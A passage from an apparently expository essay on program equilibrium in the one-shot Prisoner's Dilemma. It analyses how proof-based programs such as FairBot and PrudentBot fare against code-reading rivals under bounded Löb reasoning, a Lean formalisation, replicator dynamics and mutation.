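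PrudentBot looks at how its opponent treats DefectBot, a program that isn't in the match. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must consider some such third party if it is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only its opponent's behaviour towards X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

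### Cooperating until betrayed

At each stage, FairBot cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every earlier stage. If you read the stages as rounds of a repeated game, this strategy is grim trigger, which is less forgiving than tit-for-tat because it defects forever after the opponent's first defection.

The comparison explains a weakness of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. A WaitFairBot defects at stages 0 to K whatever its opponent does. After that it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every stage from K onwards. Like a grim-trigger player, FairBot reacts to the early defections by defecting forever, so the two never cooperate. Any other modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, because WaitFairBot behaves just like DefectBot until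 then.

The resemblance does not extend to the payoffs. A grim-trigger player loses 1 to a defector in the first round and, like tit-for-tat, has to make up this loss by playing other cooperators. FairBot loses nothing by cooperating with DefectBot at stage 0, because the stages are steps in a calculation and the programs play only the move it settles on. An opponent that cooperates for a thousand stages and then defects also gains nothing, since FairBot settles on defection too. PrudentBot has no close counterpart in the repeated game of the previous section, where players see only the moves of their own match.

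### The outcomes for the five programs

CliqueBot's matches can be worked out without stages. CliqueBot defects against the other four programs because their code differs from its own. A sound system can't prove that CliqueBot cooperates, so FairBot and PrudentBot defect against it. Each cell in the table gives the row program's move, then the column program's move.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CliqueBot |
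|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | C, C |

These moves give the payoffs already listed for the five programs. The outcomes hold for programs that can search through proofs of any length.

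You can't use the stages to work out how a program fares against opponents that compare code. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues show that JustBot acts exactly as FairBot does against every modal agent. But an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot. JustBot finds a proof that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, while the opponent defects because JustBot's code isn't FairBot's. The same opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate in their own match.

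### Proofs of limited length

The bounded FairBot considers only proofs of at most k characters. The infinite regress seems a more serious problem for this program, because each step might use up some of those characters. If k is too small to fit any relevant proof, the program defects against everyone, including copies of itself.

Critch proved that cooperation returns when the budget is large enough. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. His bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

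If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The function f sets how long a proof may be. For the bounded FairBot, f(k) = k, and p(k) is the statement "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". The code makes the required implication true, as in the unbounded case, so every bounded FairBot with a budget above k̂ cooperates with its copy.

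The theorem requires a proof system that can represent every computable function, write numbers compactly, as binary notation does, and use abbreviations. If a statement has a proof of k characters, the system must also be able to prove that fact in some number of characters E(k). The limit f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for any constant c. Critch argues that in practical systems E(k) should be roughly proportional to k, so f would only have to grow faster than log k.

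The logarithm appears because one general proof covers all budgets. That proof has some fixed length N, and applying it to a particular budget k takes about 2N + log k characters plus a constant, since you only need to write out k. Raising the budget from a thousand to a billion increases the length of k from 10 binary digits to 30 (own calculation). The budget grows faster than the length of the proof, so the proof fits within every sufficiently large budget.

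Critch extends this to programs with different code and different budgets. He considers programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent cooperates, within their budget plus an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold. The result doesn't cover PrudentBot, which requires more than a proof that the opponent cooperates.

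### The machine-checked version

Critch estimated informally how much work it takes to check proofs. Duclaux and colleagues replace this estimate with a theorem about one specific proof system, PA with added symbols for the two actions. They prove that E(k) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is much weaker than Critch's estimate but still good enough, because any power of log k eventually falls below k. Ignoring constants, though, k does not permanently exceed (log₂ k)¹⁶ until about 3.5 × 10³² (own calculation). The polynomial is only an upper limit, so the budget that two FairBots need may be far smaller, but nobody has computed it.

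The whole theory is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and about 96,000 of those lines are for the bound on E(k). AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, since the kernel checks them all. A reader still has to check that ten basic definitions, such as the definition of proof length, mean what they should.

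Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. Some outcomes hold at every budget, such as the bounded FairBot's defection against DefectBot, which follows from soundness alone. Others, including FairBot's cooperation with itself, hold only when the budget is large enough.

One of the settled pairings is the bounded FairBot against CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed as an open problem in 2022. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, you get another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite moves. Since FairBot can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects. It earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

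### Can a program certify that another search fails?

The nine remaining pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which also affects the bounded PrudentBot. Before cooperating with a bounded FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it searches all proofs of up to k characters and finds none showing that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to prove, in at most k characters, that this search fails.

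For any particular k the failure is provable, since there are only finitely many texts to check, but a proof that checks them one by one would be vastly longer than k. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by assuming that PA is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues note that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. If PrudentBot alone had a larger budget for its second test, FairBot would still have to prove within its own budget that this test succeeds (own observation).

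Some failed searches cannot be proved to fail within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues construct a program that searches for a proof, of length at most k, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound system it can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, which means "this program defects against itself" is true but has no proof of length k or less. A short proof that the search fails would amount to a short proof of this statement, so there isn't one.

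This doesn't settle the case of FairBot and DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues connect that case to the length of a proof system's shortest proof that none of its own proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this length is at least nᵋ for some ε above 0. PrudentBot could certify FairBot's failure within budget only if there were such a proof of about n characters. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that establishes whether one exists.

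The next table shows what the bounded PrudentBot does for large budgets under each answer, again with its own move first.

| Opponent | No certificate fits the budget | A certificate fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| Bounded FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| Bounded PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |

The other outcomes in the table for the five programs don't depend on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that no certificate fits, and repeat their population simulations under the opposite assumption. PrudentBot also defects against CliqueBot, so under the default it would treat all five programs exactly as DefectBot does (own comparison).

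## The case that selection favours proof-based cooperators

The simplest argument that selection favours proof-based cooperators relies only on FairBot defecting against DefectBot and cooperating with its own copies. Neither outcome depends on the open question about proof length.

### FairBot among defectors

Suppose that a share x of a large population runs FairBot and everyone else runs DefectBot. A FairBot meets another FairBot with probability x and earns 2, and it earns 0 in its other matches, so it averages 2x. DefectBot earns 0 against both. The mean payoff is x × 2x = 2x², and the replicator equation becomes

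dx/dt = x(2x − 2x²) = 2x²(1 − x).

The right-hand side is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so FairBot's share of the population grows however small it is at the start. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, had to start above 1/18 of the population to spread in ten-round matches.

FairBot spreads slowly at first because its advantage is proportional to its share of the population, x, whereas a mutant with a fixed advantage grows exponentially. While x is small, dx/dt is approximately 2x², so FairBot takes about 1/(2x) units of time to become common. From 1%, it takes about 51 units to reach half the population and fewer than 3 more to reach 99%. From 0.1%, it takes about 502 units to reach half (own calculations).

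Here x is the combined share of all versions of FairBot, since FairBots with different code cooperate if their proof budgets are large enough. Ten different FairBots with 0.1% each therefore grow like one group with 1%. Ten different CliqueBots with 0.1% each earn nothing from one another, so together they need about 513 units of time to reach half the population, compared with 51 for the FairBots (own calculation).

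A single FairBot in a finite population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with. It earns 0, as the defectors do, so only chance can produce a second copy. The next table compares its probability of taking over the population with that of a single tit-for-tat player, under the imitation rule used earlier for the repeated game (own calculations). One match between programs counts as ten rounds to make the stakes equal, so mutual cooperation is worth 20.

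| Population size | Tit-for-tat | FairBot | A neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 10.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

A single FairBot's chance of taking over a population of defectors falls roughly as the inverse square root of the population size, while tit-for-tat's falls exponentially. Reading code is therefore an advantage in very large populations, where tit-for-tat could not displace defectors. The chance that a single DefectBot takes over 100 FairBots is below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

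### Why a population of defectors is not stable

DefectBot is a symmetric Nash equilibrium strategy, but a FairBot mutant does equally well against it, with both earning 0. Neutral stability therefore requires DefectBot to earn at least as much against FairBot as FairBot earns against its own copies. DefectBot earns 0 and FairBot earns 2, so DefectBot is not neutrally stable. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* explains that every symmetric Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation. A population consisting only of DefectBots therefore stays as it is, but it moves away from that state once it contains any FairBots.

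The same argument applies to any population of a deterministic program s, one that always makes the same move against the same opponent, if s defects against its own copies. Such a population earns 0. FairBot never earns less than 0, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If FairBot earns more than 0 against s, it invades immediately. If it earns exactly 0, both programs defect in that match, so s also earns 0 from FairBot. FairBot then wins the tie-break because it earns 2 from its own copies (own derivation).

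Two copies of a deterministic program always make the same move, so a population that runs only one such program either cooperates completely or defects completely. If FairBot is among the possible mutants, a population that defects completely is not neutrally stable.

In the repeated game, by contrast, always-defect is neutrally stable. A mutant can tie with always-defect only by defecting against it in every round. The mutant then sees the same moves when it plays its own copy, so it defects in every round there too and gains nothing (own derivation). Mutants that read code can avoid this because they can recognise each other before the first move.

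### Why FairBot keeps its place

Torstensson, an economist at Lund University, points out that tests of stability don't show how a strategy became common. The growth equation shows how FairBot can become common, at least among defectors. The case also rests on a proof that FairBot is neutrally stable against every deterministic program.

Assume that FairBot's proof system is sound and its budget is large enough for it to cooperate with its copies, so FairBots earn 2 from each other. Let m be any deterministic mutant (own derivation).

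1. If FairBot defects against m, then m earns 0 or −1 from FairBot. This is less than 2, so m does worse than the residents.
2. If FairBot cooperates with m, it has found a proof that m cooperates with it. The proof system is sound, so m really does cooperate. Then m earns exactly 2 from FairBot, which ties with the residents, and FairBot earns 2 from m.
3. After a tie, the rare meetings with mutants decide. FairBot earns 2 from m. Two copies of m make the same move, so they earn either 2 or 0 each. FairBot therefore does at least as well as m.

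Step 2 of the proof uses soundness. Without it, a mutant might defect against FairBots that cooperate with it, earn 3 from each of them and spread. The earlier assumption that FairBots earn 2 from each other relies on Löb's theorem. If their budget is too small, they earn 0 instead, and the first comparison does not exclude a mutant that also earns 0 against them.

With the payoffs used here, the result also holds for mutants that choose at random, provided that FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent is certain to cooperate. Steps 1 and 2 still hold for average payoffs. In step 3, two players together earn at most 4, so two copies of m average at most 2 each (own derivation).

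Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, connect this test to the replicator equation. When players meet in pairs, neutral stability implies Lyapunov stability, which means that a population starting close enough to the resident state stays close to it but need not return to it fully. In a population that starts with 98% FairBot, 1% CooperateBot and 1% DefectBot, DefectBot initially earns 0.03 on average and FairBot earns 1.98. DefectBot therefore dies out quickly, and CooperateBot ends at almost exactly its initial 1% (own calculation).

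### A contest between eight programs

With only two programs, FairBot may have succeeded because its opponent was easy, so Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs together. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, the bounded FairBot and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The other four run the opponent's code against test programs instead of searching for proofs.

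| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move |
| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a test program that copies what its opponent does to it |

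Unlike tit-for-tat in the repeated game, TitForTatBot responds to how its opponent would treat CooperateBot, not to how the opponent has treated TitForTatBot itself. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot can therefore exploit it, as OBot does. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot and earns 3.

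The next table converts the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved into payoffs for the row program. The last column is the program's average payoff when all eight programs are equally common (own calculations). The bounded FairBot's results against DBot and EBot depend on the open question about proof length. For these, the table uses Duclaux and colleagues' default assumption that there is no short enough proof that a search failed.

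| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot | CupodBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
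| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

FairBot has the highest average payoff in an equal mixture of the eight programs. DefectBot earns more than FairBot only against CooperateBot, and only by 1. Selection therefore favours DefectBot over FairBot only when CooperateBot is common.

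### The equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues computed every Nash equilibrium of this eight-program game, including those in which a player chooses a program at random. Many of the equilibria form continuous sets, and listing a set's corners, called extreme equilibria, describes the whole set. They found 21 extreme equilibria in three separate components.

| Component | Extreme equilibria | Possible choices for each player | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff |
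|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | FairBot; or 1/3 FairBot and 2/3 CooperateBot; or 1/3 FairBot and 2/3 TitForTatBot; or 1/9 FairBot, 2/3 CooperateBot and 2/9 TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

Each player can use any of the four choices in the first row, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 equilibria. FairBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in all of them, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that it is the only program both players need.

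The fraction 1/9 follows from the payoff table (own derivation). Let c and t be the shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in a cooperative mixture, with FairBot making up the rest. DefectBot earns 3c against this mixture, which must be at most 2, so c is at most 2/3. OBot earns 2c + 3t, which must also be at most 2. The combined share c + t is largest when c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot. The other programs set no tighter limit. FairBot protects the mixture because DefectBot and OBot earn nothing against it.

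The other two components are equilibria, but both can be invaded. Against any mixture of DefectBot and OBot in the bottom row, FairBot earns 0, as the residents do, but it earns 2 from its copies, so it grows at the same rate of 2x²(1 − x) as among DefectBots alone. In the partly cooperative mixture, the residents average 3/2, and FairBot and DefectBot would each earn the same. The tie-break favours both invaders, because each earns more from its copies than the residents earn from it, with 0 against an average of −1/2 for DefectBot and 2 against 5/6 for FairBot (own calculations).

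### A thousand starting populations

To find out which component a population reaches, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations uniformly at random from all possible divisions among the eight programs. They followed each one under the replicator equation for 100,000 units of time, and for up to a billion if it had not settled. They counted a population as settled only if no program was earning more than the mean and the shares had stopped changing, then checked its final state against their list of exact equilibria.

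All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from 99.6% to 100%. The populations differed in which programs were present at the end, where a program counts as present if it makes up at least one millionth of the population.

| Programs present at the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
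| FairBot alone | 8 |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | 7 |

FairBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot usually survived too, because they do as well as FairBot once the programs that exploit them have gone. Duclaux and colleagues note that DefectBot, DBot and EBot could invade a population of only CooperateBots, and OBot could invade one of only TitForTatBots, but no program in the library earns more against FairBot than FairBot does.

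The sampling method makes this result a weaker test than it appears. With uniform draws over eight programs, FairBot starts below 1% of the population in about 7% of runs and below 0.1% in 0.7%. DefectBot starts with more than half the population in about 8 runs out of 1,000 and almost never starts above 90% (own calculations). The experiment therefore tests mixed populations well but provides little evidence about a rare mutant entering an established population of defectors. The growth equation is better evidence for that case.

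### Programs built to punish FairBot

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries. When they removed CupodBot, all 1,000 populations again reached full cooperation. They also tried a harder test by adding hostile programs.

No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues make this point but do not expect such opponents to arise naturally. Duclaux and colleagues built two of them. DupocTrollBot defects against the exact code of the bounded FairBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. CupodTrollBot does the same but targets CupodBot. With both in the library, 97.5% of the runs reached full cooperation. Of the other 25 runs, 23 were still at full defection after a billion units of time.

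When DupocTrollBot is common, FairBot's share can fall to almost nothing, because DefectBot scores 3 against DupocTrollBot and FairBot scores 0. DefectBot then drives out DupocTrollBot by exploiting it, which leaves mostly DefectBot and OBot. After that, FairBot's share x can grow only at a rate of 2x²(1 − x). A share that needs more than a billion units of time to recover is below about 5 in 10 billion (own calculation). Under the replicator equation, these populations are still returning to cooperation. In a real population of fewer than two billion, however, such a share is less than one individual, so FairBot would have died out and would have to arise again by mutation.

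The fourth library adds two more provers. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation, and DIMDID defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. All 1,000 populations again reached full cooperation, and CIMCIC survived alongside FairBot in every one. No program can exploit CIMCIC, for the same reason as with FairBot, and it makes the same move as FairBot against each of the original eight programs. But its code is different, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it, while CIMCIC defects and earns 3, as DefectBot does. A population consisting only of CIMCIC is also a fully cooperative equilibrium of this library (own check of the outcomes), so FairBot no longer needs a 1/9 share, although some proof-based cooperator is still necessary.

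This result is encouraging for proof-based cooperation in general but a little discouraging for any one version of it. A program that singles out one piece of code does much less harm when several differently written provers cooperate with each other.

The last check concerned the open question about proof length. If short enough proofs of failed searches exist, FairBot cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. With the original eight programs, the game then has two more isolated equilibria with partial cooperation. No population settled on partial cooperation, and 95.9% reached full cooperation. The remaining 41 were still at full defection after a billion time units, in a state that FairBot invades very slowly. The invasion may be slow because FairBot now earns 2 from DBot while DefectBot still earns 3, which gives DefectBot an edge over FairBot against two programs instead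 of one (own comparison).

### What the experiments leave out

The library has no programs that act at random, though these have done well in practice. Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports the outcome of a 2013 tournament, the source of some of the library's programs, in which the entrants could read each other's source code. Of the 21 entries, the three with the highest scores all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Such a program would not upset the cooperative equilibria. If it cooperates with a fixed probability, it earns at most 2 against every mixture in the fully cooperative component, provided that FairBot defects against anyone who isn't certain to cooperate (own calculation). It could still change which component a population reaches, since it would exploit CooperateBot along the way.

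CliqueBot is also missing. CliqueBot and FairBot defect against each other and cooperate with their own kind, so in a population of only these two, whichever has more than half takes over (own calculation). Everyone cooperates in either outcome, but FairBot survives in only one. Neutral stability protects FairBot against rare mutants but does not guarantee its survival against a rival that is already common. Reading code without searching for proofs does not guarantee cooperation either. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied the replicator equation to language-model agents that wrote code-reading programs, and both the cooperative and the deceptive type were stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

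These simulations deduct nothing from a program's payoff for searching for a proof. Barasz and colleagues warn that even the bounded programs might need intractably long computations. They give this, and the assumption that code is exchanged perfectly reliably, as reasons not to conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. A deduction for proof search also brings back a threshold. If running FairBot reduces its payoff by k per match, it earns 2x − k among DefectBots and grows only when its share x is above k/2. With a deduction of 0.1, which is 5% of the payoff from mutual cooperation, FairBot dies out if it starts below 5% of the population (own calculation). That is close to the threshold for tit-for-tat in ten-round matches.

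Finally, the simulations include neither mutation nor chance because they use the replicator equation, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* classes as non-innovative. In 992 of the 1,000 runs with the original library, the population ended as a mixture of FairBot with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both, all earning 2. In a finite population, the shares of these strategies would drift, and mutation would occasionally reintroduce DefectBot and OBot.

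## The case that proof-based cooperation drifts away

CooperateBot earns as much as FairBot in a population of FairBots. In June 2013, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, based an objection on this tie just after Barasz and colleagues had announced their paper there. The commenter argued that populations of FairBots are unstable because FairBot cooperates with too many programs.

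The commenter argued that a FairBot population accumulates mutations until exploitable programs such as CooperateBot appear. Once these are common enough, programs that exploit them, such as DefectBot, appear and multiply, even though the remaining FairBots defect against the exploiters. The commenter expected this to end in mutual defection unless the population happened to reach a clique, since CliqueBots defect against every mutant from the start.

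Another reader asked what kind of uncertainty would break cooperation between two FairBots but not between two CliqueBots, and why FairBot couldn't be amended to handle it. The commenter answered that FairBots have the opposite problem, because they keep cooperating when they shouldn't. Elsewhere, a participant suggested tracing how the shares of all the programs change from any starting point, and expected to find lines of equilibria as well as single points. The mixtures of FairBot and CooperateBot form such a line, because both programs earn 2 in every mixture.

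Under the commenter's definition, an equilibrium is stable if, when one player shifts a tiny probability onto a different program, the other player still has no better reply and the player who shifted earns strictly less. Mutual FairBot fails this test because a player who occasionally submits CooperateBot still earns 2. Mutual DefectBot, where the process was supposed to end, also fails. A player who occasionally submits FairBot still earns 0 against DefectBot, and the other player can then do better by switching to FairBot (own check). The objection is right that FairBots can't keep CooperateBots out, but it doesn't follow that the population ends up defecting.

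### Outbreaks of defection

Three programs are enough to test the argument. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot. Their average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2(c + f) − d
- FairBot: 2(c + f)
- DefectBot: 3c

When DefectBots are very rare, the other two programs earn 2 and DefectBot earns 3c, so DefectBot can invade once c exceeds 2/3. The commenter's "certain mass" of exploitable programs is therefore two thirds of the population.

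FairBot always earns d more than CooperateBot. Under the replicator equation, ln(f/c) therefore rises at the rate d, which means that FairBot gains on CooperateBot whenever there are defectors around. FairBot also gains on the population as a whole. Subtracting the mean payoff from FairBot's payoff leaves 2df, so

df/dt = 2df².

This is never negative, so FairBot's share doesn't fall during an outbreak, even while DefectBots are multiplying (own derivation). DefectBots can't exploit FairBot, so they gain share only by displacing CooperateBots, and they run out of CooperateBots to exploit.

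The outbreak follows the same equations as a simple epidemic. Write u = c/f for the number of CooperateBots per FairBot and v = d/f for the number of DefectBots per FairBot. If you measure time in units that stretch as FairBot becomes rarer, the replicator equation becomes

du/ds = −uv and dv/ds = uv − 2v.

In the standard model of an epidemic, u would be the number of people who can still catch the disease and v the number who have it. DefectBots increase while u is above 2, which is the same condition as c > 2/3 when d is tiny. The quantity u + v − 2 ln u stays constant, so the end point of an outbreak can be calculated without a simulation. The next table gives the end points for outbreaks that begin with a negligible number of DefectBots (own calculations).

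| CooperateBot before | Highest share of DefectBot | CooperateBot after | FairBot after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 63% | 37% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 89% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The further CooperateBot's share of the population has drifted above two thirds, the more widely defectors spread and the more fully FairBot's share recovers as a result. In this model, every population that contains any FairBots ends up with no defectors and with CooperateBot at no more than two thirds.

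The same threshold holds for other exploitable mutants, as long as the program exploiting them earns nothing from FairBot. An exploiter that earns something from FairBot must cooperate with it, so FairBot also gets 2 from the match. For example, PrudentBot can enter at any positive share of CooperateBot, but FairBots lose nothing to it.

### Losing the last FairBot

DefectBots can't drive FairBot out, so the objection holds only if something else can eliminate FairBot. Drift can do this in a finite population if no DefectBot arrives in time to start an outbreak.

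Neutral drift is as likely to lower a program's share of the population as to raise it. A single CooperateBot in a population of N FairBots grows to two thirds of it with probability 1.5/N. If no defector appears after that, CooperateBot takes over completely with probability 2/3 and otherwise disappears. With 1,000 programs and the imitation rule used earlier, a complete takeover requires about two million decisions about whether to copy. If one decision in 100,000 produces a DefectBot by mutation, about 20 DefectBots will arrive during that time, and those that arrive after CooperateBot has passed two thirds can set off an outbreak (own calculations). Mutations have to be much rarer than that for drift to complete the takeover unopposed.

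In a very large population, DefectBots are always present because mutation keeps producing them, so they constantly hold CooperateBot back. This works even if mutation is heavily biased against FairBot. Suppose that FairBots turn into CooperateBots at a small rate m, that both turn into DefectBots at a small rate n, and that nothing ever turns into a FairBot. CooperateBot then settles at a share of

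2m/(3m + n),

which is always below 2/3 (own derivation). It is 50% if the two rates are equal and about 65% if m is ten times n. FairBot persists without any new FairBots arising, because the trickle of defectors gives it just enough of an advantage to replace what mutation destroys. The result requires both rates to be small, and it breaks down if n is so small that DefectBots are sometimes absent.

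If an outbreak starts with very few FairBots left, they can die out by chance, because they rarely meet each other among defectors and so have almost no advantage. Under the same imitation rule, and again counting one match between programs as ten rounds, 10 FairBots among 990 DefectBots take over the population with probability 34%. The probability is 81% for 30 FairBots and above 99.9% for 100 (own calculations). The number of FairBots needed to make extinction unlikely grows with the square root of the population size, so the share needed shrinks as the population grows.

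If FairBot disappears, DefectBot takes over from CooperateBot, and the population defects until mutation produces a new FairBot that spreads. In the limit of very rare mutations, the population is nearly always uniform and cycles from FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot and back to FairBot. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found a cycle in the same order with tit-for-tat in place of FairBot.

The move from FairBot to CooperateBot is the slowest. A single CooperateBot's chance of taking over a FairBot population of size N falls as 1/N, while a single FairBot's chance of taking over a population of defectors falls only as about 1/√N. As the population grows, the wait to leave FairBot therefore lengthens faster than the wait to return to it. If every type of mutant is equally likely, a population of 1,000 spends about 97% of its time at FairBot and 3% at DefectBot (own calculation).

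But FairBot may well be a less likely mutant than the others, because it contains a proof search, while CooperateBot and DefectBot need only one line of code each. If FairBot mutants are a hundred times rarer than the others, the population of 1,000 spends 74% of its time at DefectBot, and a population of 10,000 spends 47% (own calculations). Designers who already know about FairBot could reintroduce it as easily as any other program, so a population of them would be closer to the case where all mutants are equally likely.

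### When searching for proofs has a cost

The same commenter noted that mutual PrudentBot isn't even a Nash equilibrium if the game penalises complicated programs. The same is true of FairBot. Suppose that FairBot loses k in every match for its proof search, while CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBot earns 2 and the residents earn 2 − k. Selection then favours CooperateBot, so its spread no longer depends on chance.

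The cost also makes DefectBot a strict equilibrium against these two programs, because FairBot now earns −k among defectors instead of tying with them at 0. This produces the k/2 threshold in the last section, which is 5% for k = 0.1.

There is also a mixture of all three programs in which everyone earns the same. CooperateBot earns k more than FairBot from not searching for proofs but loses d by being exploited, so the two are equal when d = k. DefectBot earns as much as they do when 3c = 2 − 3k. The mixture is therefore

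CooperateBot 2/3 − k, FairBot 1/3, DefectBot k,

and every program in it earns 2 − 3k on average. With k = 0.1, this is 57% CooperateBot, 33% FairBot and 10% DefectBot, with a payoff of 1.7.

To find out whether a population near this mixture returns to it, one can approximate the replicator equation by a linear one close to the rest point. The matrix of that linear equation, called the Jacobian, has trace 2k/3 and determinant k(2 − 3k)/3. Its eigenvalues are

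k/3 ± √(10k²/9 − 2k/3).

For k below 0.6, the expression under the root is negative, so the population circles the rest point. The circles grow because the term k/3 is positive. With k = 0.1, each turn takes about 27 units of time and multiplies the distance from the rest point by about 2.4 (own calculations).

The population can't settle into a permanent cycle further out either. When the equations are written in terms of the ratios u and v and divided by uv, their divergence is k/u + k/v. This is positive everywhere, so the Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test for equations in two variables, rules out closed orbits. For any cost between 0 and 2/3, almost every starting mixture of the three programs ends with all DefectBots (own derivation). This outcome was predicted in the 2013 objection, and under the replicator equation it occurs without chance events.

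The next table shows one population over time with k = 0.1 (own calculations). The population starts from the same mixture as in the last section, where k was 0 and CooperateBot stayed at about 1%.

| Time | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 46 | 50% | 50% | below 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 80 | 3% | 97% | below 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 138 | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |
| 145 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

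At first, the FairBots drive the DefectBots almost to extinction. The CooperateBots then replace the FairBots because they don't lose payoff by searching for proofs. The DefectBots begin to recover at around time 51, but their share is so small that they take another 87 units of time to catch up with the CooperateBots. By then the FairBots' share is far below the 5% they need.

No real population is large enough for a share of 1 in 10³⁰ to mean anything. The DefectBots would have died out, and the later course would depend on when mutation brought them back. If they return early, while there are still plenty of FairBots, the outbreak is small. Suppose that each FairBot and each CooperateBot turns into a DefectBot at a rate n per unit of time, with no other mutations. A mixture close to the rest point becomes stable against small disturbances when

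n > 2k²/(3 − 5k).

For k = 0.1, the rate has to exceed 0.8% per unit of time, while for k = 0.01 about 0.007% is enough (own derivation). If proof search takes few resources, a small but steady supply of defectors can sustain a mostly cooperative population, because it stops the other programs from going without FairBot for too long. A population of DefectBots also remains stable, so the outcome depends on the initial mix of programs.

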